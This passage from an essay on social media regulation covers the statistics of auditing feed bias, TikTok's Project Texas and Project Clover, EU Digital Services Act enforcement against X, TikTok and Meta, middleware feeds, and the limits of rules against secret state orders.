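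The formula gives about 10,800 videos in each group. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of a small difference. Detecting a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would need only about 2,300 videos per group.

The formula is valid only for independent videos, and videos in one feed are not independent. Once an account has watched one clip about Taiwan, it is likely to get more. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of videos per account and ρ measures how alike the videos in one account's feed are, from 0 (no more alike than videos from different accounts) to 1 (identical in the respect being measured). If each account watches 200 videos and ρ is 0.01, researchers need about 32,000 videos per group, from about 160 accounts. If ρ is 0.05, they need about 118,000 videos per group, from nearly 600 accounts.

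This correction also reduces the effective sample size of very large studies. Zannettou and colleagues' volunteers averaged about 26,500 views each, so with ρ at 0.01, their 9.2 million views would carry about as much information on a question like this as 35,000 independent views.

Mistakes in sorting the videos add to the problem. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts that came across more than 80,000 videos, too many to sort by hand, so they used a language model. In a trial on 350 videos, the model identified the topic correctly 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were mostly false positives. That is good performance, but false positives matter a great deal when the subject is rare. If a model wrongly labelled 3 per cent of unrelated videos as being about Taiwan, a fall in the true share from 2 to 1.5 per cent would be measured as a fall from about 4.9 to 4.5 per cent. To detect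 it, researchers would need nearly 30,000 independent videos per group instead of 10,800.

The company does not have this problem. If TikTok's 170 million American users each watched ten videos a day, its servers would record enough views for both groups in about a second. A rule that lets auditors use the company's logs would therefore do more to expose a small tilt than adding test accounts would.

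Researchers can't tell from a gap in coverage whether anyone intended it, even when they are certain the gap exists. Coverage of Taiwan, for example, might fall because a crisis ended or a popular creator left.

### Project Texas and Project Clover

TikTok tried to earn trust without a sale. Its American programme, Project Texas, carried out parts of the security agreement that the government had rejected, including the separate subsidiary and Oracle's role. Shou Chew told Congress in 2023 that the company had already spent about $1.5 billion on the project.

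The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2024 that managers at TikTok sometimes told Project Texas staff to share data with colleagues elsewhere in the company, including ByteDance employees, without using official channels. It also reported that ByteDance's staff in China updated the algorithm so often that the project's employees struggled to check every change. That summer the Justice Department told the appeals court that employees had sent Americans' personal data through Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system, and that some of it had ended up on servers in China. Some of those messages may predate the safeguards.

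The *Journal*'s account came from people inside the project rather than an outside monitor. It suggests that the separation existed on paper and in the server rooms, but weakened whenever colleagues needed something from each other. The amount of code was another obstacle. According to the government, Oracle would need three years to review its roughly two billion lines. By then, much of the code would have changed.

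TikTok's European programme, Project Clover, had a named outside monitor from early on. TikTok (2024) put the programme's cost at more than €12 billion over ten years and described the British security firm NCC Group as an independent overseer that checks data controls, monitors data flows and reports anomalies. TikTok pays NCC, so NCC is independent in the same way as an accountant hired by a client.

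Individual audit checks can be narrow. NCC Group's *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (2025) describes tests of what data TikTok's Android, iPhone and web apps collected, whether the European privacy policy listed all of it, and where the apps sent it. These tests would catch an app that secretly sent contact lists to Beijing, but they follow the data only as far as the first server. They would not detect an engineer in China later opening the records on that server.

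The Irish regulator's fine in 2025 concerned that kind of remote access. In early 2025, about when NCC published its summary, TikTok discovered that it had stored some European data in China. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the fine and the finding against TikTok, but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending transfers to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*).

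Both projects gave outsiders more access than most platforms allow, but TikTok decided what the monitors looked at. When something went wrong, the public learned of it from sources other than the monitors' reports.

### Europe's rules for every owner

The strictest rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, wherever their owners are based. Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must pay for an independent audit, give qualified researchers access to data, and offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must also publish the main criteria their recommender systems use.

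These rules would cover some of what Musk did in 2023. A secret multiplier for the owner's posts would probably be a ranking criterion that the company should have disclosed, whatever its purpose. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, can also demand internal records such as the settings log. In January 2025 it asked X for documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve records of further changes until the end of the year.

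The DSA's weak point is that each company writes its own risk assessment. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X has produced three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok, though it is built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users were asking Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. One of X's reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks how much self-assessment is worth if a platform can choose which of its services to assess.

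Regulators have begun to punish poor assessments. The Commission fined the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million, partly because Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service and whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, sees a shift towards testing platforms' evidence and methods. She was writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that favours strict enforcement.

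Researchers' access to data has been harder to secure. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as counts of likes and reposts, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by regulators have also been able to apply for non-public data.

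### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It objected to the site's blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy and which might mislead users about who was genuine, and to failures over X's advertising archive and researchers' access. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts. The Commission began investigating X's recommender system in December 2023. In January 2026 it widened that inquiry and opened another into Grok, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In July it approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X and Musk are still trying to have the fine annulled. Musk also challenged an investigation by Ireland's media regulator and lost in the High Court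 on 18 November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026).

TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising archive by making binding commitments in December 2025. The Commission has since made several preliminary findings against the company. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's "addictive design", meaning features such as infinite scroll and autoplay together with a highly personalised feed. In November it objected to the "For You" feed itself, which can lead a user who watches videos about sadness or body image to more and more of the same (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit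 holes’*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* describes much the same accusation against Meta in July 2026, covering Instagram and Facebook. On 3 December the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

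A Chinese-owned platform and an American one have thus faced nearly identical complaints about the same features, as the engagement view would predict. A change of owner would not have fixed the problem on either platform.

### Does the Commission pick political targets?

The Trump administration calls the DSA censorship. In December 2025 it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and on four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the court case on X's side, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach". The Commission's spokesman said it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

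The Commission's record doesn't fit a campaign against American companies very well. Temu's fine was larger than X's, and TikTok has faced more findings about its feed than any American platform. The order of cases doesn't clearly suggest a grudge against Musk either. X was fined over researchers' access while TikTok and Meta had reached only the preliminary stage, but the Commission had opened its case against X first, in December 2023. It opened TikTok's in February 2024 and Meta's that April.

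Still, the Commission is a political body that decides which cases to open and how quickly to pursue them. An accusation that it treated one company too leniently, or another too harshly, would be hard to disprove from the cases it chose to bring. Independent judges can review its decisions, and the decision on X is the first to reach the General Court.

The US Justice Department's legal argument is stronger than its complaint of overreach. The Commission held Musk and several companies jointly liable, and based the fine on the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk" or that of X's holding company. The department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that this ignores the legal separation between shareholders and companies, and reaches businesses with no connection to the service. Whoever is right, the dispute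 shows that a regulator enforcing rules of conduct still has to know who controls the platform in order to know whom to punish.

It also shows that a company's home state can resist enforcement against the company. A rule deters companies less if enforcing it might lead to a visa ban or a trade dispute for the regulator's government.

### Could users choose who ranks their feed?

Under another proposal, a platform would host the posts and let outside providers rank them. Francis Fukuyama and others at Stanford called such providers "middleware" in 2020. A user might pick a feed that a newspaper, a church or a university designed. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, already lets users subscribe to feeds that other people built.

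A provider that skewed its ranking would affect only its own subscribers, and they could compare the results with a rival's. An owner who wanted to promote his own posts to everyone would have to persuade many providers to help.

But suppose Lantern, the imaginary Norwegian app, opened its feed to outside providers. Its engineers in Brazil could still delete a video, or leave it out of the pool, before any provider ranked it. Each provider would also need data about its subscribers to rank well, so more companies would hold viewing histories, and a hostile state could set up an attractive provider. Letting users choose a provider therefore addresses manipulation through ranking much better than it addresses access to data, which it could widen.

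Most people also keep the default feed, as most participants in the *Nature* experiment had done on X. Some platforms make the alternative inconvenient. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users choose a feed without profiling and have that choice last, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one. On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that the most effective way to reject a subject, marking videos as "Not Interested", was hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. When accounts later watched a few videos on the subject, many of their feeds filled with it again. A choice of provider would need a prominent, permanent switch to help more than a small minority.

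### Where rules of conduct fall short

Rules work best against conduct that is repeated and leaves evidence outside the company. Addictive design, scam advertisements and poor protection of children are visible to any user, and a regulator has time to build a case over a year or two because the conduct will probably continue. Rules can also deal with employees who misuse their access, if the rules require logs and somebody reads them.

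Audits and rules of conduct cover only what the rules define. The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but counts as advertisements only posts that someone has paid the platform to promote. Solarova and colleagues created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each pairing a minor with an adult who had the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The formal advertisements shown to the minors were not targeted at their interests, as the law requires. But influencers' paid partnerships and brands' own promotional videos were targeted at the minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than formal advertisements were targeted at the adults' interests. The study used only six accounts, though the difference was large.

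Secret compulsion by the home state is the hardest case for rules of conduct. A company that receives a secret order may break its own country's law if it tells an auditor. It also has to weigh the fine for obeying the order against the punishment at home for refusing. TikTok's revenue in 2024 was about €21 billion, so the Commission could have fined it at most about €1.3 billion on that basis. If auditors had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of discovering that it had obeyed an order from Beijing, the expected fine would be about €250 million. The maximum would be several times higher if the Commission treated all of ByteDance as one unit, as it did with Musk's businesses. But ByteDance earns most of its money in China, where the government could close its apps and arrest its managers.

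An order to hand over data is even harder for auditors to detect, because copying a file doesn't change the feed. Auditors of American companies have the same problem. The DSA's auditors can ask Meta how it protects Europeans' data, but a US surveillance order may forbid Meta from telling them what it has handed over.

Some rules could make a secret order less useful. A regulator could require that nobody in the home state be able to open users' records, that staff in two countries approve each change to the ranking, and that an outside body keep the log. Officials in Beijing could still order an engineer to act, but the engineer could not do it alone. Project Clover was moving toward such rules, and its record shows how hard it is to maintain this separation inside one company. The stricter the rules, the closer they come to a qualified divestiture in which the old owner keeps only its shares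 and profits.
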